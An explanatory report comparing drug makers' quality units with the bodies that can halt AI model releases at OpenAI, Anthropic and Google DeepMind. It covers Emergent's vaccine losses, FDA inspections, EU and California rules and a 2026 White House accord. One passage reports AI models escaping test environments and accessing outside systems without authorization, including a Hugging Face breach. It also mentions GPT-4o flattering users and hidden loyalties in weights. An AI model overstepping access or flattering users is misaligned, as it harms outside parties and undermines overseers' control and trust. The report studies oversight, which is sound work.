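The payment terms also did little to encourage quality. AstraZeneca paid Emergent more than $21 million for 18 batches that the plant aborted or rejected, and the government's monthly fees did not depend on good output.

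### Rejecting batches and fixing the process

The losses continued for more than a year. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions Rendered 135 Million...* (2022) puts the final total at 525.2 million doses, which matches the sum of the separate figures.

| Vaccine | When Emergent made it | What happened | Doses (millions) |
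|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson | Nov 2020–Apr 2021 | 13 of 24 batches aborted or rejected | 195 |
| AstraZeneca | Jul 2020–Apr 2021 | Batches aborted or rejected | 45.6 |
| AstraZeneca | Jul 2020–Apr 2021 | Expired before use | 59.6 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Aug 2021–Feb 2022 | 6 of 15 batches aborted or rejected | 90 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Aug 2021–Feb 2022 | The other 9 batches later judged unusable | 135 |

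The investigators calculated these figures by converting batches into doses, at roughly 15 million for each Johnson & Johnson batch and 2.4 million for each AstraZeneca batch. They counted aborted batches, which the plant stopped before they were finished, so many of the "destroyed" doses never existed as vaccine. Some of the expired doses came from a rejected batch, so the total may count a few twice. It also seems to include four AstraZeneca batches that Emergent cut short to make time for changes in the plant.

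The FDA eventually released 11 of the 39 Johnson & Johnson batches, or about 165 million doses, and about 15 million AstraZeneca doses. All 11 Johnson & Johnson batches were made before the shutdown.

Rejecting batches largely protected patients but did much less to fix the plant. Emergent aborted or rejected seven AstraZeneca batches in October and November 2020 because of microbial contamination, and AstraZeneca's specialists stayed through December to help remove the source. The plant then lost six more AstraZeneca batches by April. Microbes also ruined two Johnson & Johnson batches in March and April, at about the time the cross-contamination came to light.

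The FDA's decisions that June show that a regulator can reject batches that pass their tests if the process that made them was bad. *Assessment of certain Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine Batches* (Marks, 2021) considers four batches that Emergent had made under the same conditions as the contaminated one. Emergent had tested every batch and found the wrong virus only in that one. Marks refused the other four because Johnson & Johnson could not exclude contamination and nobody had shown that a low level would be harmless. Poor waste handling therefore led to the loss of five batches, equivalent to about 75 million doses.

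He accepted two earlier batches, although the plant had not fully complied with GMP when it made those either. The plant was producing little waste at the time, and distance and timing had kept that waste away from the ingredients. The test results were good, and there was a public health emergency.

A quality unit can reject a batch with one decision, but fixing a process may require new equipment, weeks of training or a slower schedule, and the unit seldom controls any of these. Because it approves procedures, Emergent's quality unit could in principle have refused to allow the new waste route. But FDA inspectors found that the written procedure for Area 3 no longer matched what workers did, so approving the document gave the unit little control over the waste.

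Turnover in quality leadership made this harder. The senior quality job at Bayview changed hands twice between August 2020 and April 2021, and the company's top quality job changed hands twice between November 2020 and October 2021. Mary Oates, who took the top job in November 2020, had previously run global quality operations at Pfizer. She reported directly to Emergent's chief executive, a formally strong position, but within months she had to deal with a badly run plant that was already working at full capacity.

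Some quality staff also knew of an effort to hide a possible problem from the FDA. On 11 February 2021, about an hour before inspectors toured the plant, employees removed bright yellow "hold" tags, which marked a possible quality problem, from two containers of Johnson & Johnson drug substance. Employees put the tags back that evening. Four days later, an outside consultant wrote that the purpose was "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers. According to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, several senior managers knew, including Bayview's senior director of quality.

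When BARDA asked about possible causes of the contamination, a senior Emergent executive suggested a reply that answered none of the agency's questions. A company spokesman insisted that Emergent had been "forthcoming with the FDA" (KFF Health News, *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*, 2022).

The episode with the tags does not show that anyone released a bad batch, but inspectors can't press for repairs to faults they never see. Johnson & Johnson learned of the episode in 2022 and treated it as misconduct rather than incompetence. It gave notice that it would end its contract that July.

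### Did the emergency justify the risk?

Emergent's defense is that waiting also does harm, which any organization in a hurry could argue, including an AI developer racing its competitors. It was a serious argument in 2020, when thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day. A government that waited for proof that a vaccine worked before paying anyone to make it would have lost months. Making vaccine early mainly risked money and materials, because companies could still discard a bad batch before anyone received it.

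The need for early doses justifies starting production before the trials were finished. It is a weaker excuse for letting workers move between two live-virus areas without a recorded shower, since preventing that would have taken little time. Larger repairs might have taken months, but rushing did not deliver the early doses that would have made it worthwhile. The FDA authorized the first two Johnson & Johnson batches from Bayview on 11 June 2021, about seven months after production of that vaccine began. AstraZeneca's vaccine did somewhat better, with nearly 16 million doses exported to Mexico, Canada and Brazil between March 2021 and February 2022.

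Emergent made 24 batches of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in about five months, or nearly five a month, and lost 13 of them. By a rough calculation, it would have produced about as much usable vaccine if it had spent the first two and a half months on repairs and then made only good batches at the same rate.

But a pause of that length might not have been enough. In April 2021 Emergent called the faults "correctable" in its *Statement on Issuance of Form FDA 483 at Emergent Bayview Facility*. It then spent nearly four months on repairs, with help from Johnson & Johnson and outside experts, while AstraZeneca's vaccine was no longer in the building. In July the FDA still had five concerns, including training and decontamination, but did not object to a restart. None of the 15 batches that followed was usable. European inspectors reported in 2022 that contamination was still "not under control",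 and Canada and South Africa also found that the plant did not comply with their rules. The government might have done better to use a different plant, if one had space.

HHS had paid Emergent $330 million by the time it ended the contract in November 2021. It did not ask for the money back, partly because the FDA had cleared some of the vaccine. Johnson & Johnson put its costs from the cross-contamination at more than $11 million.

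The harm to people's health is much less certain. Fortune (2021) reported that American officials still expected the country to have enough vaccine for every adult by the end of May despite the lost batch, so the loss probably mattered more abroad. A statement from a hearing that May, published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2021), blamed Emergent for delaying the vaccination of millions of people around the world. That is plausible, since poorer countries were severely short of vaccine, but the investigators did not estimate how many people fell ill or died while they waited.

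## What inspections show about quality units across the industry

The failures at GSK, Ranbaxy and Emergent became public because they were unusually serious. The FDA's inspection data cover many more plants, most of which never make the news, and inspectors cite weak quality units more often than any other fault. But the data rarely show whether a quality unit tried to stop a batch and was overruled, or never tried.

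### How often inspectors cite the quality unit

FDA inspectors cited 21 CFR 211.22(d), which covers the quality unit's written procedures, 243 times on Form 483s in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). It accounted for 8.6 percent of all drug citations, more than any other provision, according to GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, a trade analysis of FDA figures. It was also the most cited provision in fiscal 2024, and an FDA investigator said the top citations had mostly stayed the same over the years, according to RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*.

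Warning letters follow a similar pattern. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) counted 135 letters that followed an inspection, and 62 of them cited 211.22. Sixteen of the 135 concerned clinical trials, so more than half of the 119 letters about manufacturing cited the quality unit.

| Rule | Form 483 citations, fiscal 2024 | Form 483 citations, fiscal 2025 | Warning letters, fiscal 2025 |
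|---|---|---|---|
| 211.22, quality unit | 184 (paragraph d only) | 243 (paragraph d only) | 62 (any paragraph) |
| 211.192, investigating failures | 116 | 164 | 47 |
| 211.100(a), production procedures | 109 | 162 | 51 |
| 211.160, laboratory controls | 109 (paragraph b only) | 121 (paragraph b only) | 33 (any paragraph) |

The rise in citations of paragraph (d) probably doesn't mean that quality units got worse. The FDA carried out 1,248 drug quality inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 972 the year before, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Both years had about 19 of these citations per 100 inspections. The comparison is rough because other kinds of inspection can also produce a Form 483, and the figures in the FDA's *Inspection Observations* leave out forms that inspectors prepared by hand.

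Most of the 62 warning letters cited 211.22 as a whole. Only 17 named paragraph (a), paragraph (d), or both. Paragraph (a), which contains the power to reject a batch, does not appear in GMP Insiders' list of the ten provisions that inspectors cited most often on Form 483s. Inspectors can document a missing procedure much more easily than a quality manager's fear of rejecting a batch.

American firms received 85 of the 135 letters. Many of the firms that received letters make over-the-counter products such as hand sanitizers, sunscreens and pain-relief creams, and Hartmann and Oestreich put 61 of the letters in this group. Companies can sell many over-the-counter drugs without an approved application, so the FDA may not look closely at a plant until its products are already on sale.

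The share of over-the-counter makers depends on how one classifies the letters. Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu (2025), in *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance*, reviewed 85 letters to drug product makers and found 54 citations of 211.22 and its paragraphs. They put over-the-counter makers at only 11 percent, based on how the FDA identified firms, whereas Hartmann and Oestreich counted any firm whose letter mentioned an over-the-counter product.

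Large companies also receive these letters. In June 2026 the FDA published one to Genzyme Ireland, which makes a hemophilia treatment and a drug that suppresses the immune system. Investigators found that the company's quality unit there had failed in its duties (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records*). *At the Half* (2026), a mid-year review by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, lists inadequate quality units as a recurring problem in this year's letters to foreign manufacturers.

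### Units without authority and units that did not do their work

A quality unit can fail because managers won't let it reject anything, or because its staff don't test materials and read records. These faults need different remedies, but the FDA often uses a single phrase for both. In a January 2026 letter, it told an Arizona company that its unit was "not enabled to exercise proper authority and/or has insufficiently implemented its responsibilities". In August it told a Californian company that its unit could not fully exercise its "authority and/or responsibilities". Counting letters by this wording would not separate the two failures, so the details of each letter matter more than the phrase.

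The Arizona letter, the FDA's *Signature Formulations, LLC* (2026), concerns a firm that made children's toothpaste on equipment it also used for products with potent ingredients. In December 2025 the firm recalled one lot of toothpaste and one of mouthwash because they might contain hormones. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone properly tested incoming ingredients, investigated failures or checked how long the products would last.

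The company replied that it did not make drugs. It also said it had rewritten its procedures to define the unit's role more clearly. The FDA found this inadequate because the company had not explained how the unit would get enough resources, and it asked for a plan to give the unit both resources and authority. The FDA had cited similar violations in 2018. Nothing in the letter suggests that management shipped a batch the unit had rejected. The company had little reason to build a working quality unit if it didn't think it made drugs.

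The Californian case, described in the FDA's *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026), is harder to classify. K.C. made sterile over-the-counter products and checked its filling line with media fills, in which workers run the line with a nutrient broth instead of the drug. If microbes grow in the broth, the line may be contaminating the product. Media fills failed in June, September and November 2024, but K.C. kept making and releasing sterile drugs. It investigated the failures late and attributed them to causes it could not support with evidence.

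K.C. investigated complaints according to which client had made them rather than how serious they were, which suggests commercial pressure. Other faults look more like neglect, since the unit let staff miss stability tests or run the wrong ones. K.C. promised to improve how the unit escalates problems "to ensure proper awareness", so senior managers may not have known about some of them. The letter doesn't establish whether anyone in the quality unit had tried to stop the releases.

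On 18 February 2026, K.C. recalled everything it had made between late March and early November 2024. This was 15 months after the last failed media fill and five days after FDA inspectors finished their visit. The inspection very likely prompted the recall. But the FDA had already sent K.C. a warning letter about similar violations in August 2023 and met with the company in January 2025, and K.C. still had not fixed the plant.

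### A drug maker that relied on AI agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small firm in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including two that it sold for shingles and genital herpes. During a three-day inspection in October 2025, FDA investigators found insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors.

The firm had released its products without testing them for microbes. It had not adequately tested its ingredients, some of which were at high risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without checking their reliability. According to the warning letter that followed in April, the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

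Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, and nobody had adequately reviewed these documents. The investigators also pointed out that the firm had never validated its manufacturing process, meaning it had not shown that the process could reliably make a good product. Purolea replied that it had not known this was a legal requirement, because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

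The FDA treated the lack of review as a violation of 211.22(c). If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this work, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces. The 1978 regulation already covered this case because it makes the unit responsible for approving a procedure regardless of who or what drafted it.

This was the first time the FDA had cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI in meeting its GMP obligations, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who specializes in FDA matters, told RAPS the problem was that nobody had reviewed the documents and nobody at the firm knew enough to recognize a mistake. Richardson did not think the agency objected to AI drafting itself (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use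 of AI in drug manufacturing*).

If Richardson is right, a human signature would not have helped much, because a reviewer who had never heard of process validation could have read every page without noticing that it was missing. The FDA's letter partly addresses this by advising the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter, but some of its products were still on sale and had not expired. The FDA asked how the firm would verify that these products met their specifications. It also told Purolea that the shingles and herpes products were unapproved new drugs, which it could not legally sell however well it made them.

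### What the counts leave out

The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* explains that the law requires the agency to choose plants for inspection by risk, taking into account the kind of drug, past recalls and earlier inspection results. Some inspections follow a complaint. Inspected plants are therefore probably worse than average, so the figures are not a reliable estimate of the share of all quality units that are failing.

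Comparisons between countries are also unreliable. In fiscal 2025 the FDA gave its worst classification to 21.6 percent of inspections in the United States but only 8 percent in China. Chinese plants may not be better, because the FDA has traditionally announced foreign inspections in advance, which gives plants time to tidy up, and it may choose plants differently in each country. The FDA also sends warning letters to some Chinese firms after requesting records, without visiting them. Hartmann and Oestreich found that 13 of the 22 warning letters that followed a request for records in fiscal 2025 went to firms in China.

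The largest gap concerns the quality unit's successes, because the public seldom finds out when it rejects a batch before shipment. Companies with approved drugs must tell the FDA within days about serious quality problems in products already on the market, and they filed 4,059 such initial reports in fiscal 2025. No comparable public count exists for rejected batches. Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway, because a plant that rejects nothing may have an excellent process or a quality unit that approves everything.

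### Whether the system improves quality

The law requires every drug plant to have a quality unit, so researchers can't compare plants with and without one. They have mostly studied inspections instead.

Anand, Gray and Siemsen used FDA inspection results from drug plants to study whether established routines decay (*Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, 2012). They found that compliance tended to slip over time, which suggests that a plant needs regular outside pressure to keep following its own procedures, apparently even when a quality unit works there every day.

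Who inspects a plant may also matter. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) linked seven years of FDA inspections of medical device plants to later recalls. The risk of a recall was about 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit to the same plant than after the first, and about 57 percent higher after the third. The most likely explanation is that investigators become less alert in a familiar place, and the obvious remedy is to rotate them. However, the study covers devices, and an employee of a quality unit sees the same plant far more often than any investigator does.

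*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh and colleagues, 2025) matched generic drugs made in the United States with drugs made in emerging economies, mostly India, that had the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. In the sample of 2,443 drugs, those made in India had 54 percent more reports of severe adverse events, meaning hospitalization, disability or death. Older drugs accounted for most of the difference. Noh and colleagues suspected that intense price competition had led manufacturers to cut costs.

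Plants in both countries that supply the American market must have a quality unit with the same legal powers. If the difference in adverse events is real, those powers aren't enough to produce equal quality. But doctors and patients report these events voluntarily, and the study could not show that a manufacturing fault caused any particular injury.

Product testing provides some more reassuring evidence. The FDA tested more than 160 over-the-counter cough, cold and allergy products for two toxic solvents that had recently killed children in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. None exceeded the safety limit. Even if these products had been a random sample, up to about 2 percent of the market could still have been contaminated. The tests also don't show whether the clean result was due to quality units, suppliers or the FDA's own warnings.

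The case for inspections is fairly good, while the case for the internal quality unit rests mainly on reasoning and on individual batches, such as the contaminated vaccine at Emergent. A rule that applies to every manufacturer is hard to evaluate, so the weaker evidence for the unit doesn't show that it does little.

### What the system costs

Companies rarely publish what they spend on their quality units, and a total would be hard to define because a sensible manufacturer would do much of the testing anyway. The cost of repairing a neglected system is easier to see. The FDA recommended an outside consultant in 87 percent of the letters that Pazhayattil and colleagues reviewed. K.C. suspended production, hired several consultants and agreed to have one oversee its quality unit for six months.

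Faults at a plant also delay new products. The FDA examined nearly 10,000 applications from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a plant, including requests to change approved drugs. By May 2026, it had declined to approve 12 percent of them in their current form because of concerns about the plant. In more than half of these cases, the plant already had a known or suspected serious compliance problem. Missing or poorly documented quality unit oversight was among the three most common citations behind the delays. The FDA says companies could have avoided many of these delays by choosing compliant plants.

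The most serious consequence is a drug shortage when a plant stops production. Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug center, and the economist Marta Wosinska explained the problem in *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (2013). Hospitals can see the price of a generic injection but not how carefully the manufacturer made it. A firm that spends more on maintenance and quality therefore can't easily charge more, and its competitors can undercut it. Eventually something breaks or becomes contaminated. Because a few firms make most of these drugs on lines that are already busy, nobody else can quickly replace the lost supply.

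Later evidence fits this account. An FDA-led task force studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and traced 62 percent of the shortages to manufacturing or quality problems (*Drug Shortages*, 2019). In late 2022, FDA inspectors visited a plant in India where Intas made about half of the American supply of cisplatin, a basic cancer drug. They found bags of shredded records and serious failures in the quality unit. Intas stopped production, and in a survey the following spring, 70 percent of large American cancer centers reported a cisplatin shortage.

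In 2012 Republican staff of the House oversight committee argued that FDA enforcement had shut down too much of the country's capacity to make generic injections. Woodcock and Wosinska's account suggests that the shutdowns were mostly a delayed result of neglect. Even so, deciding whether to shut a failing plant is hard, because patients may be worse off with no drug than with one from a badly run factory.

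ProPublica reported in 2025 that the FDA had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on foreign factories since 2013, largely to prevent shortages. A manufacturer that knows it is hard to replace has less reason to fear the regulator, and its own quality unit has a weaker argument for stopping production.

### How much the FDA can inspect in 2026

Inspections have mostly recovered from the pandemic. The FDA carried out more than 1,300 drug quality inspections in fiscal 2019, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*, compared with 1,248 in fiscal 2025. Almost all of the increase from the previous year came from American plants, where inspections rose from 432 to 702, while foreign inspections rose only from 540 to 546. The FDA lists 5,953 plants that supply the American market, so at this rate it would take nearly five years to inspect each one once.

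Staffing is the main constraint on FDA inspections. GAO found that since late 2021 investigators had generally left faster than the FDA could hire replacements. By June 2024 the agency had 51 vacancies among the investigators who inspect drug manufacturers, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. The agency then lost many employees in 2025 and still had over 1,000 open jobs of all kinds in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

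Hartmann and Oestreich note that the departures did not seem to reduce the number of warning letters in fiscal 2025, but training a new investigator takes time, so the effect may come later. In August the FDA (2026) acknowledged that growing travel demands can limit how many inspections it completes. It has set up a council of leaders from across the agency to coordinate inspections. It also relies on inspections by trusted foreign regulators, including 61 drug quality inspections in fiscal 2025.

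In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more prescription drugs itself. *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026) reported that the agency had until then only periodically tested a sample. If the agency chose some of the drugs at random and published the results, outsiders could begin to estimate how often quality units release drugs that fail.

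## Who can stop a model release at AI companies now

The law gives a drug maker's quality unit the power to reject a batch, and managers cannot abolish that power. AI developers mostly decide for themselves who reviews a model and what happens if the reviewer objects. Recent laws require some developers to write down their procedures and follow them, but let the company choose who makes the decision.

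A body that can block a public release may have no say over the training data, the training run or the company's own use of the model. Its power also depends on who can override its refusal or dismiss the reviewer, and whether anyone outside the company would find out if they did.

### OpenAI's committee can halt a release

Of the large developers, OpenAI has the strongest formal veto over model releases. Its Safety and Security Committee was formed in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

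The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to stop this. They agreed not to, on conditions set out in Delaware's statement of no objection and California's memorandum of understanding with the company:

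- The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
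- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The second condition resembles the quality unit's power to hold back material that has passed every test. The last condition gives outsiders some warning if OpenAI tries to weaken the committee. But when the conditions took effect, the other committee members also sat on the company's board, so only the chair was clearly separate from it. The conditions also don't specifically cover rejecting training data or a checkpoint that OpenAI uses only internally.

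The committee's members are part-time directors, and employees do the detailed work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on models that could cause severe harm, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The company's leaders appoint the group and can decide without it, so that it cannot block a release by delaying. The board may reverse the leaders' decisions, but only those it knows about.

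In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out that OpenAI had just announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Critical is the highest rating in the framework, which calls for OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The team's work may have moved elsewhere in the company. Still, if executives could remove the staff who produce the committee's evidence, the committee would be like a quality unit without a laboratory.

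In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is good evidence that safety concerns can outweigh the wish to ship, but weaker evidence of the committee's power, because a chief executive who shelves a model is more like a production manager scrapping a bad batch than an independent quality unit rejecting one. The committee's record is confidential. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

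### Anthropic's policy and its trust

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic is expected to delay unilaterally mainly when it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would not help if less careful developers carried on.

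That is a serious argument, but the change also shows the weakness of a rule that a company writes for itself. A drug plant cannot loosen a specification without its quality unit's approval. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the scaling policy after consulting the company's trust, and no regulator had to agree to the 2026 revision.

The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. ICH Q7, the standard for active drug ingredients, does not let a person with production responsibilities make the final decision on a batch. A chief scientist at an AI company is close to the equivalent of a head of production, so a similar rule for AI models would probably exclude Kaplan, even though he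 may well know better than anyone what the models can do.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and outside experts review them in some circumstances. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. Reviewers can criticize Anthropic's reasoning in a risk report but cannot withhold approval of a model.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, sits above the executives and elects a majority of the board. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

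The trust therefore has more influence over who runs Anthropic than over any particular model. If trustees learned that the chief executive planned to release a model with a hidden loyalty, they could elect different directors, who could replace the chief executive. This could work against prolonged misconduct, but it would probably be too slow to stop a release scheduled for the next morning. The trustees would also need someone inside the company to tell them about the plan.

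### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, gives the release decision to groups of senior staff. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before the model's external launch. For some capabilities that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, the same kind of review applies to large-scale use inside Google.

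An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named bodies that could approve the response to a dangerous capability, including the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In 2025 the company's chief operating officer and its head of responsibility led the first council, and Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the second. These executives have the standing to say no to a product team, but their superiors at Google can move or dismiss them. The framework has no procedure for cases where a council refuses and Google's leadership wants to go ahead.

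Google's review of large-scale internal use goes beyond what the attorneys general specifically required of OpenAI, but it has less outside backing. No public official gets notice if Google changes the councils, and outsiders sometimes learn about the evidence late. In March 2025, for example, Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available several weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

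### Holds before a model leaves the company

A veto over public release can't prevent harm that a model does during testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

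OpenAI's best-known case was a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The New York Times reported that staff had raised concerns months earlier about the security of model testing and that the company had ignored them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that executives had called for faster testing, which then took place without appropriate security checks. If the report is right, the staff needed the power to stop a test, which a veto over release would not have given them.

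Anthropic has since tried something closer to quarantine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI systems more capable. He described this as an experiment.

Anthropic's two-week hold gives staff time to look for a hidden loyalty before the model can pass it on to a successor. The hold has a fixed length and covers only one kind of use, whereas a drum of drug ingredients stays in quarantine until the quality unit approves it. The hold would be closer to the drug rule if the model stayed out of research until a named reviewer had signed off on it.

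Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. A chief executive can clearly stop training and release quickly, but can presumably restart them too, so these holds provide little protection if a reviewer needs to refuse the chief executive.

### Three incidents

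On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage bad decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It began to withdraw the update three days after the launch. The testers could only advise, and their misgivings were hard to weigh against favorable numbers. OpenAI then promised to treat such behavior problems as a reason to block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative. This was an ordinary error, but a model's secret loyalty might also first appear as a vague sense that something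 was wrong.

xAI had a different problem with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI's statement called this an "unauthorized modification" and said that the person had circumvented its review of prompt changes. The company promised to publish the prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Both changes were fairly easy to notice because they altered written instructions. A similar change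 to the model's weights could have been much harder to find.

The third case concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review powerful models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India, reportedly without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the breach from an employee, according to a later account by Keach Hagey in the Wall Street Journal. The safety board could presumably have refused to approve the tests if it had been asked. The status labels in a drug plant reduce the risk that a review is bypassed in this way.

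### What Europe and California require

The European Union comes closest to requiring a separation between reviewers and developers. Companies can follow its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company assigns responsibility for serious risks at several levels. A board committee or similar body oversees the risks. At least one senior executive supports and monitors the company's risk management, and that executive must not also run activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. An internal audit function or similar body gives the board assurance that the risk management works. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing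 power. The company should also encourage employees to challenge decisions, and may not retaliate against those who report concerns to the authorities.

This would prevent a company from making its head of research the only executive who monitors the risks. But the code does not give the monitoring executive a veto. The company agrees to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it can leave that judgment to its chief executive.

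The European Commission provides the outside check. Signatories send its AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models with fines, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before each release, just as drug manufacturers don't need the FDA's approval for each batch.

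California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also cover internal governance, the use of outside assessors, and the danger that a model used internally might evade oversight. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

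SB 53 resembles 21 CFR 211.22(d), which requires written procedures, but it has no equivalent of 211.22(a), which gives the quality unit the power to reject drugs. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing and following a framework that let its chief executive decide everything. If the framework became inconvenient, the company could change it, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

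SB 53's protection for employees may matter more in practice. Staff who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a substantial danger to the authorities, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly tell their directors about the reports. Cheryl Eckard, whose warnings at GlaxoSmithKline led to no action for a year, would have benefited from a direct way to reach the board. But SB 53 does not give whistleblowers a share of a large settlement to compensate them for a lost career.

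### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, hosts the accord's text.

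The Accord lists four layers of control but had no dates at first. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the dates on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By then the list of companies included SpaceX, which had taken over xAI.

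| Layer | Its task | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
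| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
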